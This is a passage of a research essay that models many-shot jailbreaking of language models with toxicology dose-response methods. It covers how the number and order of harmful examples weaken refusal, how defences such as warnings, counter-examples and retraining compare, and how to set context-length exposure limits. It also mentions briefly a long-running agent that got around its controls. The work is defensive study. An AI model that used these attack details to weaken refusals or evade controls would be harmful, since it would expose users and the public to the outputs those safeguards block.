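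The first change is far too large to attribute to chance. It suggests that after supervised fine-tuning, the model's tendency to refuse was tied to its general willingness to help, so examples of helpfulness weakened refusal. Preference optimisation seems to have separated the two. But the preference optimisation stage also used different training data, and Dai and Patel tested only one family of models this way. The result therefore doesn't show that the training method itself was responsible. It also doesn't explain dilution in Llama and Gemma, since harmless examples had almost no effect on the finished OLMo.

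### Order matters as well as amount

Dai and Patel also arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Compliance in GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed with the order.

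With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when the harmful examples came last and 22% to 32% in the other arrangements. It complied with 22.4% when given no examples. The extra risk therefore ranged from almost zero to 37% depending on the arrangement, so it could be well below or well above a benchmark response of 10%.

Dose addition and independent action use only the amounts as inputs, so each predicts a single response for 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples. Neither can predict both 22% and 51%, whatever potencies are chosen. Dai and Patel's regression has the same limitation, and its coefficients apply only to contexts where the harmful examples come last.

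In an exception to this pattern, Gemma complied slightly more when 48 harmful and 16 harmless examples alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%). When most examples are harmful, several will appear close to the request in either arrangement.

Research on how models learn from examples offers a possible mechanism. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that models paid more attention to later examples in labelling tasks. Other things being equal, the last example had about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. The models also had 24 internal components, which the paper calls brakes, that counteracted this bias. Disabling them made the model favour whichever label came last. Fine-tuning on prompts with many examples did not strengthen the brakes. These tests did not involve refusal, so they only suggest what to investigate.

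Shuffling matters much less when all the examples are harmful, because one of them always comes last. *PANDAS* (2025) reports that, in preliminary tests on two models, most successful many-example attacks still worked after the examples were reordered. Position also had little effect on safety in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which moved the fragments of a harmful request between four regions of the context. The model had to put these fragments together wherever they appeared.

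The order of exposure can also matter in toxicology. In *Toxic Mixtures in Time*, Ashauer, O'Connor and Escher (2017) exposed small freshwater crustaceans to one chemical for a day and later to another for a day. Between exposures, the animals spent enough time in clean water to clear the first chemical from their bodies. A second group received the same doses in reverse order.

In three of the four experiments, damage from one chemical healed much more slowly than damage from the other. The odds of death were about 8, 2 and 27 times as high when the slow-healing damage came first, though the last figure is very uncertain (95% interval 1.6 to 473). In the fourth experiment, both chemicals caused slow-healing damage and the order made no significant difference. Ashauer and colleagues had predicted all four results from earlier measurements of recovery times. In the language models, by contrast,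 harmful examples had the most effect when they came last, as if their effect faded when harmless ones followed.

Bart, Jager and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Mixture Effects over Time with Toxicokinetic−Toxicodynamic Models (GUTS)*, point out that current methods for chemical mixtures ignore time, and derive versions of dose addition and independent action that include it. A similar approach for text could give each harmful example a weight that shrinks with its distance from the request:

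H = e^(−λg₁) + e^(−λg₂) + …

H is the effective harmful dose, g is the number of other examples between a harmful example and the request, and λ sets how quickly the effect fades. With λ = 0.1, 32 harmful examples among 64 have an effective dose of 10.1 if they come last, 5.0 if they alternate with harmless ones, 2.0 if they are in the middle and 0.4 if they come first. These values roughly reproduce the ranking Dai and Patel found, but they measured nearly identical compliance for the middle and first positions, so the formula needs testing before anyone relies on it.

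### Harmless examples as counter-evidence

Zhang and colleagues include harmless examples in their theory of safe and harmful modes. Each harmful example adds α to the log-odds of the harmful mode, and each harmless one subtracts β:

L = L₀ + α k_h − β k_b

L₀ is the starting value, and k_h and k_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. The formula always predicts dilution because Zhang and colleagues assume that β is positive, meaning that a harmless example is more probable in the safe mode than in the harmful one.

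That assumption is questionable. A model in the harmful mode might answer a question about cooking exactly as a model in the safe mode would. The example would then not be evidence for either mode, and β would be zero, which is the harmful-count hypothesis. OLMo after supervised fine-tuning would need a negative β, because harmless examples made it more compliant. Estimating β for each model would be better than fixing its sign in advance.

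Zhang and colleagues' own results do show dilution, though. They tested text attacks with four harmful examples alone and with four harmful examples mixed with four harmless ones. All seven models gave harmful answers less often with the mixture, by 0.6 to 8.0 percentage points. On average, adding the harmless examples multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 0.81. Dai and Patel's coefficients imply that four harmless examples would multiply the odds by 0.72 for Gemma and 0.75 for Llama. The results of the two studies are fairly close, even though Zhang and colleagues tested different models and altered their prompts to make them harder to refuse.

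The two papers disagree about order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accumulated evidence matters but its placement doesn't, because spreading the examples over several turns gave similar results. But they tested different ways of dividing the examples between messages and didn't compare putting the harmful ones first with putting them last. Their full theory also allows order to matter, since the evidence from each example depends on those before it, and only the simplified version, with one α and one β, rules out an effect of order.

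Their defence puts harmless examples right before the request, where Dai and Patel's results suggest they would work best. Adding five examples to every prompt reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of harmful answers to text attacks from 53% to 36%, but also lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.3. A selective version, which adds the examples only when a detector finds a moderate risk, reduced the rate of harmful answers to 24%, with an average score of 71.5. The detector can also refuse high-risk requests outright, so the harmless examples may not account for the whole improvement.

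### Why harmless text weakens refusal in other studies

Dilution seems to contradict the finding by Kim and colleagues that harmless examples weakened refusal in Llama models at least as much as harmful ones. The results may differ partly because Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models refused without examples, so compliance could hardly fall. Llama-3.1-8B already complied with 33.8% of Dai and Patel's requests, so its compliance had plenty of room to fall.

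Suppose harmless examples make a model refuse 20% of the requests it would otherwise answer, and answer 2% of those it would otherwise refuse. On requests that the model always refuses without examples, compliance rises from zero to 2%. On a set where the model complies with 33.8% of requests without examples, compliance falls to 28.4%. The examples have the same effect on each type of request in both tests, but a tester using the first set would report weaker refusal, while one using the second would report dilution.

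The two studies also used different instructions. Harmless examples may have reinforced Kim and colleagues' role-playing instruction by showing an assistant that always answers. Their contexts were also longer, at up to 128,000 tokens. Dai and Patel's longest context had 128 examples of at most 2,000 characters each, or around 64,000 tokens at four characters per token, so they could not have seen a rise that begins only beyond that length.

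It is also possible for harmless examples to raise compliance alone and lower it in a mixture. Howard, Schlezinger and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Concentration Addition Predicts Joint Effects of Aryl Hydrocarbon Receptor Agonists*, studied this kind of effect in chemicals that activate the same receptor in cells. A weak chemical activates the receptor a little, but it also takes up places that a stronger one could have used. Their model extends dose addition to substances with different maximum effects. *Exploration of Computational Approaches to Predict the Toxicity of Chemical Mixtures* gives the formula, which for two substances is:

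E = (a₁d₁/K₁ + a₂d₂/K₂) / (1 + d₁/K₁ + d₂/K₂)

E is the effect, a is the maximum effect of each substance, d its dose and K its half-effect dose. Suppose harmful examples can cause an extra risk of up to 80% and harmless ones up to 20%, both with a half-effect dose of 16 examples:

| Harmful examples | Extra risk without harmless examples | Extra risk with 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13% |
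| 2 | 9% | 16% |
| 16 | 40% | 30% |

Harmless examples alone can raise the risk to at most 20%. Adding them raises the risk when it is below 20% and lowers it when it is above. The dose-response model predicts this pattern without any interaction between harmless and harmful examples, so it is not antagonism.

Howard and colleagues tested their model on cells exposed to a dioxin and galangin, a plant compound that alone reached only 30% of the dioxin's maximum effect. The model predicted the results well, while the standard method, which treats galangin as diluted dioxin, clearly failed. Nobody appears to have tested the model on refusals. It could account for some cases of dilution, but not for the mix of 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples that lowered Llama's rate below its level with no examples. The formula cannot produce a negative extra risk when both maximum effects are positive.

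Retrieved documents can weaken refusal even when they contain no harmful examples. They differ from Dai and Patel's harmless examples, which were mostly ordinary conversation on unrelated subjects. Retrieved documents usually contain no assistant for the model to imitate, and their subject is often close to the request. A finding that one kind of harmless text dilutes harmful examples is therefore little evidence that the other does.

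Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for resolving the conflict because both research groups tested it. An experiment could use Dai and Patel's 1,404 requests with and without the role-playing instruction, and add harmful examples, harmless examples or both at several lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The examples should be in random order, with a second series that puts the harmful ones last. Reporting results separately for requests the model refused at dose zero and those it answered would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests.

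## Comparing models and setting exposure limits

Benchmark doses also let us compare models. Suppose that, given the same harmful examples, one model reaches 10% extra risk after 21 examples and another after 5.3. The examples are then about four times as potent against the second model, a ratio toxicologists call relative potency. More and colleagues mention this use of the benchmark dose, for example with organophosphate pesticides, but their guidance doesn't cover it.

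### When one ratio is enough

A single ratio describes two models only if it is the same at every level of response. Let R_A(d) and R_B(d) be the extra risks in models A and B at dose d. There must be a constant ρ for which this holds at every dose:

R_B(d) = R_A(ρd)

Multiplying a dose by ρ adds log ρ to its logarithm, so on a logarithmic dose scale, one curve is the other shifted sideways by log ρ. Toxicologists call such curves parallel.

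Hill curves that rise from zero to 100% extra risk are parallel if their steepness is the same. In the table below, model A is the invented Hill curve used earlier to calculate a benchmark dose, with a half-effect dose of 64 examples and a steepness of 2. Model B has a half-effect dose of 16 examples and the same steepness. Model C has a half-effect dose of 128 examples and a steepness of 1.

| Extra risk | Examples needed, model A | Model B | Model C | Potency against B relative to A | Potency against C relative to A |
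|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 21 | 5.3 | 14 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 64 | 16 | 128 | 4 | 0.5 |

If K is the half-effect dose and h the steepness, the potency against C relative to A at an extra risk of r is:

(K_A / K_C) × (r / (1 − r))^(1/h_A − 1/h_C)

The last part equals 1 at every r only if the steepnesses match. Judged by half-effect dose, model C is twice as resistant as model A, but at 1% extra risk it is five times as sensitive. The curves cross at 32 examples, so two accurate tests, one on each side of that point, would rank the models in opposite orders. With 8 examples, the extra risk is 1.5% in A and 5.9% in C, while with 128 it is 80% in A and 50% in C.

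To check whether the curves are parallel, a tester can fit both models' data with one shared steepness, then with a separate steepness for each, and see whether the separate fit is significantly better. A small test may miss a real difference, so it is safer to report the ratio at each benchmark response, with an interval, than to rely on a single ratio.

### Rankings that change with the dose

In *When Refusals Fail*, Grok 4 Fast refused far more harmful tasks than GPT-4.1-nano when prompts had no padding. With 200,000 tokens of padding, it refused either fewer or about as many, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting figures is right. Either way, a test on short prompts would not have predicted the change. But the result doesn't make GPT-4.1-nano the safer choice for long tasks, because with that much padding Grok 4 Fast could no longer do the harmless tasks either.

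Developers' own figures need the same care. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists answer rates of 8% and 10% on AgentHarm. We can't assume those rates hold for an agent with a long history, or even for the simplified AgentHarm tasks that Hadeliya and colleagues used.

Models can also converge without crossing. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 the same text attacks:

| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4, harmful answers | Gemini 3.5, harmful answers | GPT-5.4, extra risk | Gemini 3.5, extra risk |
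|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% | none, by definition | none, by definition |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% | 21% | 23% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 28% | 26% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% | 40% | 39% |

Gemini gave more harmful answers at every dose, but the gap shrank from 8.5 percentage points to 3.6. Nearly all of the difference was present before any examples were added, and the models' extra risks are too close to rank. Relative potency based on the raw rates would be meaningless at the low end, because GPT-5.4 needed about two examples to reach the rate Gemini had with none, making the ratio of doses infinite. Someone choosing between the models should compare their total rates of harmful answers. Extra risk is more useful for measuring how much the context contributes.

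Safety reports on models released in 2026 show large changes between versions. In one set of attacks aimed at getting help with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The odds of an answer were therefore about 7.5 times lower with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model also responds more safely when the risk comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request.

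Newer models don't always handle harmful requests better. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. A ranking based on single requests may therefore not hold for conversations. Scores from different reports are even harder to compare because the tests change. For example, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new kinds of attack.

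Checking whether two models' dose-response curves are parallel requires testing both models on the same requests at several doses. An overall score for each model isn't enough. Nobody appears to have published relative potencies for current models based on such tests.

### What training does to the curve

Relative potency gives a simple way to interpret Anthropic's results on training. In Anthropic's power law, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer after n examples is C n^(−α) + K. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised C, which made harmful answers less likely at any dose, but neither reduced α, which sets how quickly further examples help the attacker.

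Suppose training raises C from C₁ to C₂, and K is zero. If n₁ examples used to produce a certain probability, the attacker now needs n₂, where:

C₁ n₁^(−α) = C₂ n₂^(−α), so n₂ / n₁ = (C₂ / C₁)^(1/α)

If C rises by 20%, the attacker needs 1.8 times as many examples when α is 0.3, and 6.2 times as many when α is 0.1. This ratio doesn't depend on n, so the curves before and after training are parallel and one relative potency describes the change. The same is true when K is above zero if training doesn't change K, and Anthropic saw no significant shift in it. But the ratio applies to the probability of particular harmful answers, and the compliance rate may change by a different factor.

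Anthropic also tried training aimed at this specific attack. It fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, then tested it with up to 30. It used similar prompts in reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. In both cases C rose and α stayed about the same. A higher C may be enough protection if the context window is short, but with a longer window the attacker can add more examples.

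Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α on many tasks, so their curves were not parallel to those of smaller models. For example, suppose a small model has C = 4 and α = 0.2, a large one has C = 5 and α = 0.4, and K is zero for both. If these values applied to every question, the large model would give the harmful answer 0.7% of the time after one example and the small one 1.8%. After 100 examples, the large model would give it 45% of the time and the small one 20%. The curves cross at about three examples, so a test with only one or two would make the large model look safer, even though it would give the harmful answer more often in long prompts.

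Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training using a different equation. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples that probability still rose to nearly 1. They think tuning changes how likely the model is to produce a behaviour, but not whether it can.

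However, the two equations give different estimates of how much protection this provides. In the Bayesian equation, each example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so with a lower starting point the attacker needs a fixed number of extra examples. If each example doubles the odds and training cuts the starting probability from 1% to 0.01%, the attacker needs 13.3 examples to reach even odds instead of 6.6. Under the power law, training multiplies the number needed, so an attack that took 100 examples might take 620. A tester can find out which equation is closer for a given model by comparing the gap between the curves before and after training at a low response and at a high one.

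Arora and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect of training depends on the method. In small models trained on artificial data, supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the starting probabilities. Preference optimisation also changed what the models had learned about each task, and it lowered their performance on the task it was supposed to favour.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* did change the slope, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including many-example attacks that ended in a proper refusal. Unlike Anthropic, the researchers disguised half of the attacks by replacing the usual user and assistant markers with invented ones, which they believe is why the training generalised. In three of four test sets, adding harmful examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. In the fourth, the likelihood still rose, but more slowly than before.

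The model's actual answers improved too. These are the shares that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, considered appropriate after the longest attacks (28 examples in the set labelled "third" and 48 in the others):

| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first collection | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second collection | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third collection | 79% | 96% |
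| Insults | 4% | 100% |

Nobody knows whether the training keeps the slope flat beyond about 8,000 tokens, the length of the longest prompts tested. For the collection where the slope remained, the paper projects that the attack would begin to work at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, and treats this as four times the model's capacity. But Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues tested models in the family at that length, so the projection is easy to check.

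### From a benchmark dose to a limit

Toxicologists turn a benchmark dose into a limit by dividing the BMDL by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between the experiment and real life. The result is a daily intake that carries no appreciable health risk. Whether the starting point is a BMDL or a NOAEL, More and colleagues apply the same factors.

Toxicologists customarily divide the BMDL by 100. This combines a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the test animals with another factor of 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. In the rat study from the introduction, the BMDL was 2.1 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives 0.021 mg per kilogram, or about 1.5 mg a day for an adult who weighs 70 kg. Toxicologists may add further factors for a weak study or missing data.

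When there isn't enough information to set a limit, they can calculate the margin of exposure instead:

margin of exposure = BMDL / actual exposure

If people consume 0.01 mg per kilogram a day, the margin in this example is 210. A larger margin is more reassuring, and whoever manages the risk decides how large it should be.

A tester can use both calculations for language models, with logged context lengths as the exposure, but there is no good reason to keep the number 100. The tester can experiment on the same model that people will use, and so doesn't need to extrapolate from rats to humans. However, users will still make kinds of requests and write in languages that the test didn't cover, and they will eventually talk to a newer version of the model.

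Existing data don't establish the right factor for any of these, but experiments could estimate them. For unseen requests, a tester would calculate a separate benchmark dose for each category of harm and see how widely the doses vary. Anthropic's published rates for Claude 2.0 allow a crude estimate. Interpolating between the tested doses and assuming a background close to zero gives benchmark doses, for 10% extra risk, of about 20 examples for deception, 29 for regulated goods, 34 for discrimination and 49 for violence or hate, with a geometric mean of 31. If the logarithms of these doses follow a bell curve, a new category has a 95% chance of having a benchmark dose above 12 examples, which gives a factor of about 2.7.

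Even that factor would have failed for one of Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight examples. The benchmark dose for insults must therefore have been below eight. Four categories from one old model are too few to set a standard, and the insult test shows that a new category may differ from all four.

For languages, the tester would translate the same requests, have native speakers check the translations and the judge's labels, and repeat the calculation. If a service operates in only five languages, testing all five and using the lowest BMDL makes more sense than guessing a factor. For model versions, the tester would run the same test on several successive releases. Developers who retest each release before using it don't need a factor for versions.

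Multiplying the factors assumes that everything goes wrong at once. If the differences are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and each factor F covers 95% of cases, then a total factor that also covers 95% is:

F_total = exp(√((log F₁)² + (log F₂)² + …))

Multiplying factors of 2, 3 and 2 gives 12, but this formula gives 4.4. That result would be too low if the differences tend to occur together, for example if a model is weakest on unusual requests in the languages it handles least well. Multiplication is the more cautious choice until someone tests whether the differences do occur together.

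### An invented support service

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about its products. A tester replays harmless support conversations of different lengths, ending each with a harmful request, and finds a background compliance rate of 2%. With a benchmark response of 5% extra risk, the benchmark dose is 65,000 tokens and the BMDL is 40,000.

The company chooses a factor of 2.5 for unseen requests and 2 for languages, and promises to repeat the test before it adopts a new version of the model. These values are guesses, as all such values are at present. Multiplying them gives 5, so the limit is 40,000 / 5 = 8,000 tokens. The formula for independent differences would give a factor of 3.2 and a limit of about 12,700 tokens. Dividing by the customary 100 would leave 400 tokens, too few for most conversations.

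The company then looks up how long its conversations are:

| Conversation | Context length | Margin of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3,000 tokens | 13 |
| 95th percentile | 16,000 tokens | 2.5 |
| 99th percentile | 50,000 tokens | 0.8 |

A typical conversation is well within the limit. At the 95th percentile of context length, the margin is 2.5, half of what the company wanted. At the 99th percentile, the context is longer than the BMDL.

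The benefit of a length limit depends on how long the context is when someone makes a harmful request, but these percentiles describe all conversations. Suppose the company receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, of which 20 come in contexts of around 50,000 tokens, where the extra risk is 2%. Long contexts then add about 0.4 harmful answers a month (20 × 0.98 × 0.02), while the 2% background rate produces 20. The company would prevent more harm by improving refusals in short conversations than by limiting length. If 500 of the requests came in long contexts, length would add about ten harmful answers a month, and a limit would be much more worthwhile.

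The tested conversations also need to resemble the real ones. After incidents in which a model working as a long-running agent found ways around its controls, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. It argued that a test should match the range and length of the tasks in real use. For the support service, this means logging what fills the context as well as its length. A limit measured with product questions would not apply if customers began pasting in long legal documents.

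### When use exceeds the limit

The most direct response is to shorten the context, but a company whose customers need long conversations may not be able to. Summarising the older text is a compromise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how models have summarised their earlier work in long coding sessions. It also introduces another way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to preserve and retrieve context once the window is full.

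A summary might leave out a user's earlier threat to hurt someone, removing a reason for the model to be more careful with later requests. It might also preserve the pattern that weakened refusal, for example by noting that the assistant has answered everything so far. A 2,000-token summary is therefore not equivalent to 2,000 tokens of ordinary conversation, and the tester needs to measure a separate curve for summarised contexts.

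Restating the rules uses fewer resources and has strong evidence behind it, though only from one experiment with many harmful examples. Anthropic put a warning about such attacks before and after a prompt with 205 examples of deception, and harmful answers fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start reduced them only to 54%. In Anthropic's main experiment, which had no warning, Claude 2.0 reached 2% after about nine examples, so at this level of response the warning made the examples roughly 20 times less potent. The estimate is rough, partly because the rate of harmful answers at 205 examples without any defense was 73% in the main experiment and 61% in this one.

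The result doesn't show whether the warning flattened the curve or moved it to higher doses, where compliance might rise again. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for shorter prompts, but that leaves longer ones untested. Anthropic also didn't measure whether the warning made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and says future work should.

More recent models benefit from written rules too. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused many more harmful requests when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included a refusal policy, because the model reasoned about the policy before answering. Safety instructions in the system prompt also helped Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. But a system prompt comes at the start, so in a long conversation it may be 50,000 tokens away from the request. Anthropic's warning also appeared at the end of the prompt. A tester could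 place the same rules at the start, at the end or in both places to see how much position matters.

Counter-examples, which show the assistant behaving well, have a measurable cost. Zhang and colleagues compared several defences for Qwen3-VL-8B against text attacks with eight harmful examples:

| Defence | Harmful answers | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| Examples of refusals | 41.0% | 71.6 |
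| Harmless examples in every prompt | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| A defensive prompt (AdaShield) | 34.8% | 70.8 |
| Checking and revising answers (ECSO) | 29.9% | 69.7 |
| Harmless examples when a detector finds moderate risk | 24.4% | 71.5 |

The selective defence did best and lost only 0.6 points, though some of its advantage may come from the detector's outright refusals. In a separate test without any attack, adding eight harmless examples to every prompt lowered the average score from 79.1 to 76.8 in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and from 59.2 to 56.1 in the smallest model. The larger model's score on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, fell from 79.0 to 75.6. A company that added these examples to every prompt would be accepting weaker performance on all its harmless requests, which are most of the requests it receives.

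Counter-examples can even backfire. Harmless examples made one version of OLMo more compliant in Dai and Patel's tests, and weakened refusal in the Llama models that Kim and colleagues tested. Counter-examples also lengthen the context, which the developer is trying to limit. A developer should therefore measure the whole curve with the counter-examples in place before relying on them.

Retraining adds nothing to the context. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, the retrained model did as well as the original on a task that it could learn only from examples, and scored about the same on a standard conversation test (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85). It also refused fewer harmless requests. In ordinary conversations, however, two AI judges preferred the original model's answers 52–59% of the time and the retrained model's 18–23%. The researchers think this is because the retrained model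 had lost some of its explanatory style, and that more varied training data would help.

They also tested a simpler measure, which removes the user and assistant markers from what a user types. The attacker then has to invent markers to imitate a conversation. This alone stopped nearly all of the attacks in the three sets of harmful requests, but the original model still gave insulting answers more than half the time. The measure also doesn't help in a real conversation, where the markers are genuine and the context has built up on its own.

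### Attackers and new versions

An attacker doesn't have to respect any of these limits. They can choose the text, its order and its length, and try again after each refusal. The support service's limit assumes ordinary conversations, but 8,000 tokens of carefully chosen examples could weaken refusals far more than 8,000 tokens of product questions. This is a serious objection to presenting an exposure limit as a security guarantee.

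The evidence supports the objection. When Anthropic combined harmful examples with a prompt that told the model how to begin its answer, harmful answers became more common at every length. Changing the examples' format also seemed to strengthen the attack. The examples don't need to match the subject of the attack. Varied examples from other categories elicited deception about as well as examples of deception did, but a narrow set about discrimination failed. A tester who tried only the narrow set would have set the exposure limit far too high.

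Improvements to C are vulnerable for the same reason. If training raises C by 20% and a more effective prompt lowers it by the same amount, the attacker needs only the original number of examples. Anthropic also cites a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that if a model draws conclusions from its context by Bayes' rule, any behaviour it is capable of can be brought out by a long enough prompt. Real models may not meet that assumption, and their context windows are finite, but the result is a good reason not to promise that a dose is safe against every possible text.

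Attack tests are much better at showing that a limit is too high than at showing that it is low enough. An attack that succeeds with 4,000 tokens shows that a limit of 8,000 is unsafe, but even if every attack tested fails at 8,000, someone may still find one that works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same point about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A developer could publish the lowest benchmark dose found with any known attack, list the attacks tested, and lower the published dose whenever someone finds an attack that works with less.

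Exposure limits are still useful for ordinary use. Someone who becomes distressed over a long conversation isn't choosing their words to defeat the safeguards, so testing on realistic conversations can help the developer predict how the model will respond to them. The developer should state which text the limit applies to and up to what length, and make no claims about anything else.

The appropriate exposure limit also depends on how people access the model. Anthropic found that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented assistant replies, so the basic attack with many examples requires API access. A developer could therefore base its chat service's limit on natural conversations and test harmful examples separately for API customers.

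The second part of the objection is that new versions come out often. The increase from 59% to 91.5% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is large enough to make an old limit irrelevant, and Mythos 5.1's results show that a new version can also be worse in some respects. A limit should therefore specify the exact model version, reasoning setting and system prompt, and expire when any of them changes.

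Retesting is much easier than in toxicology, where a study like the one on rats takes two years. A tester can run the stored requests and contexts on a new model as soon as it's available. To save money, they could begin with three doses: zero, one near the old benchmark dose and one near the longest context in use. If the old curve fits the new results after being moved sideways on the logarithmic scale, the tester can estimate the relative potency from the shift and use it to adjust the old BMDL. The adjusted BMDL can serve as a provisional limit, with a wider margin for the uncertainty in the ratio. If the curve doesn't fit, or if the background has changed much, the tester needs to run the full set of doses on the new version.
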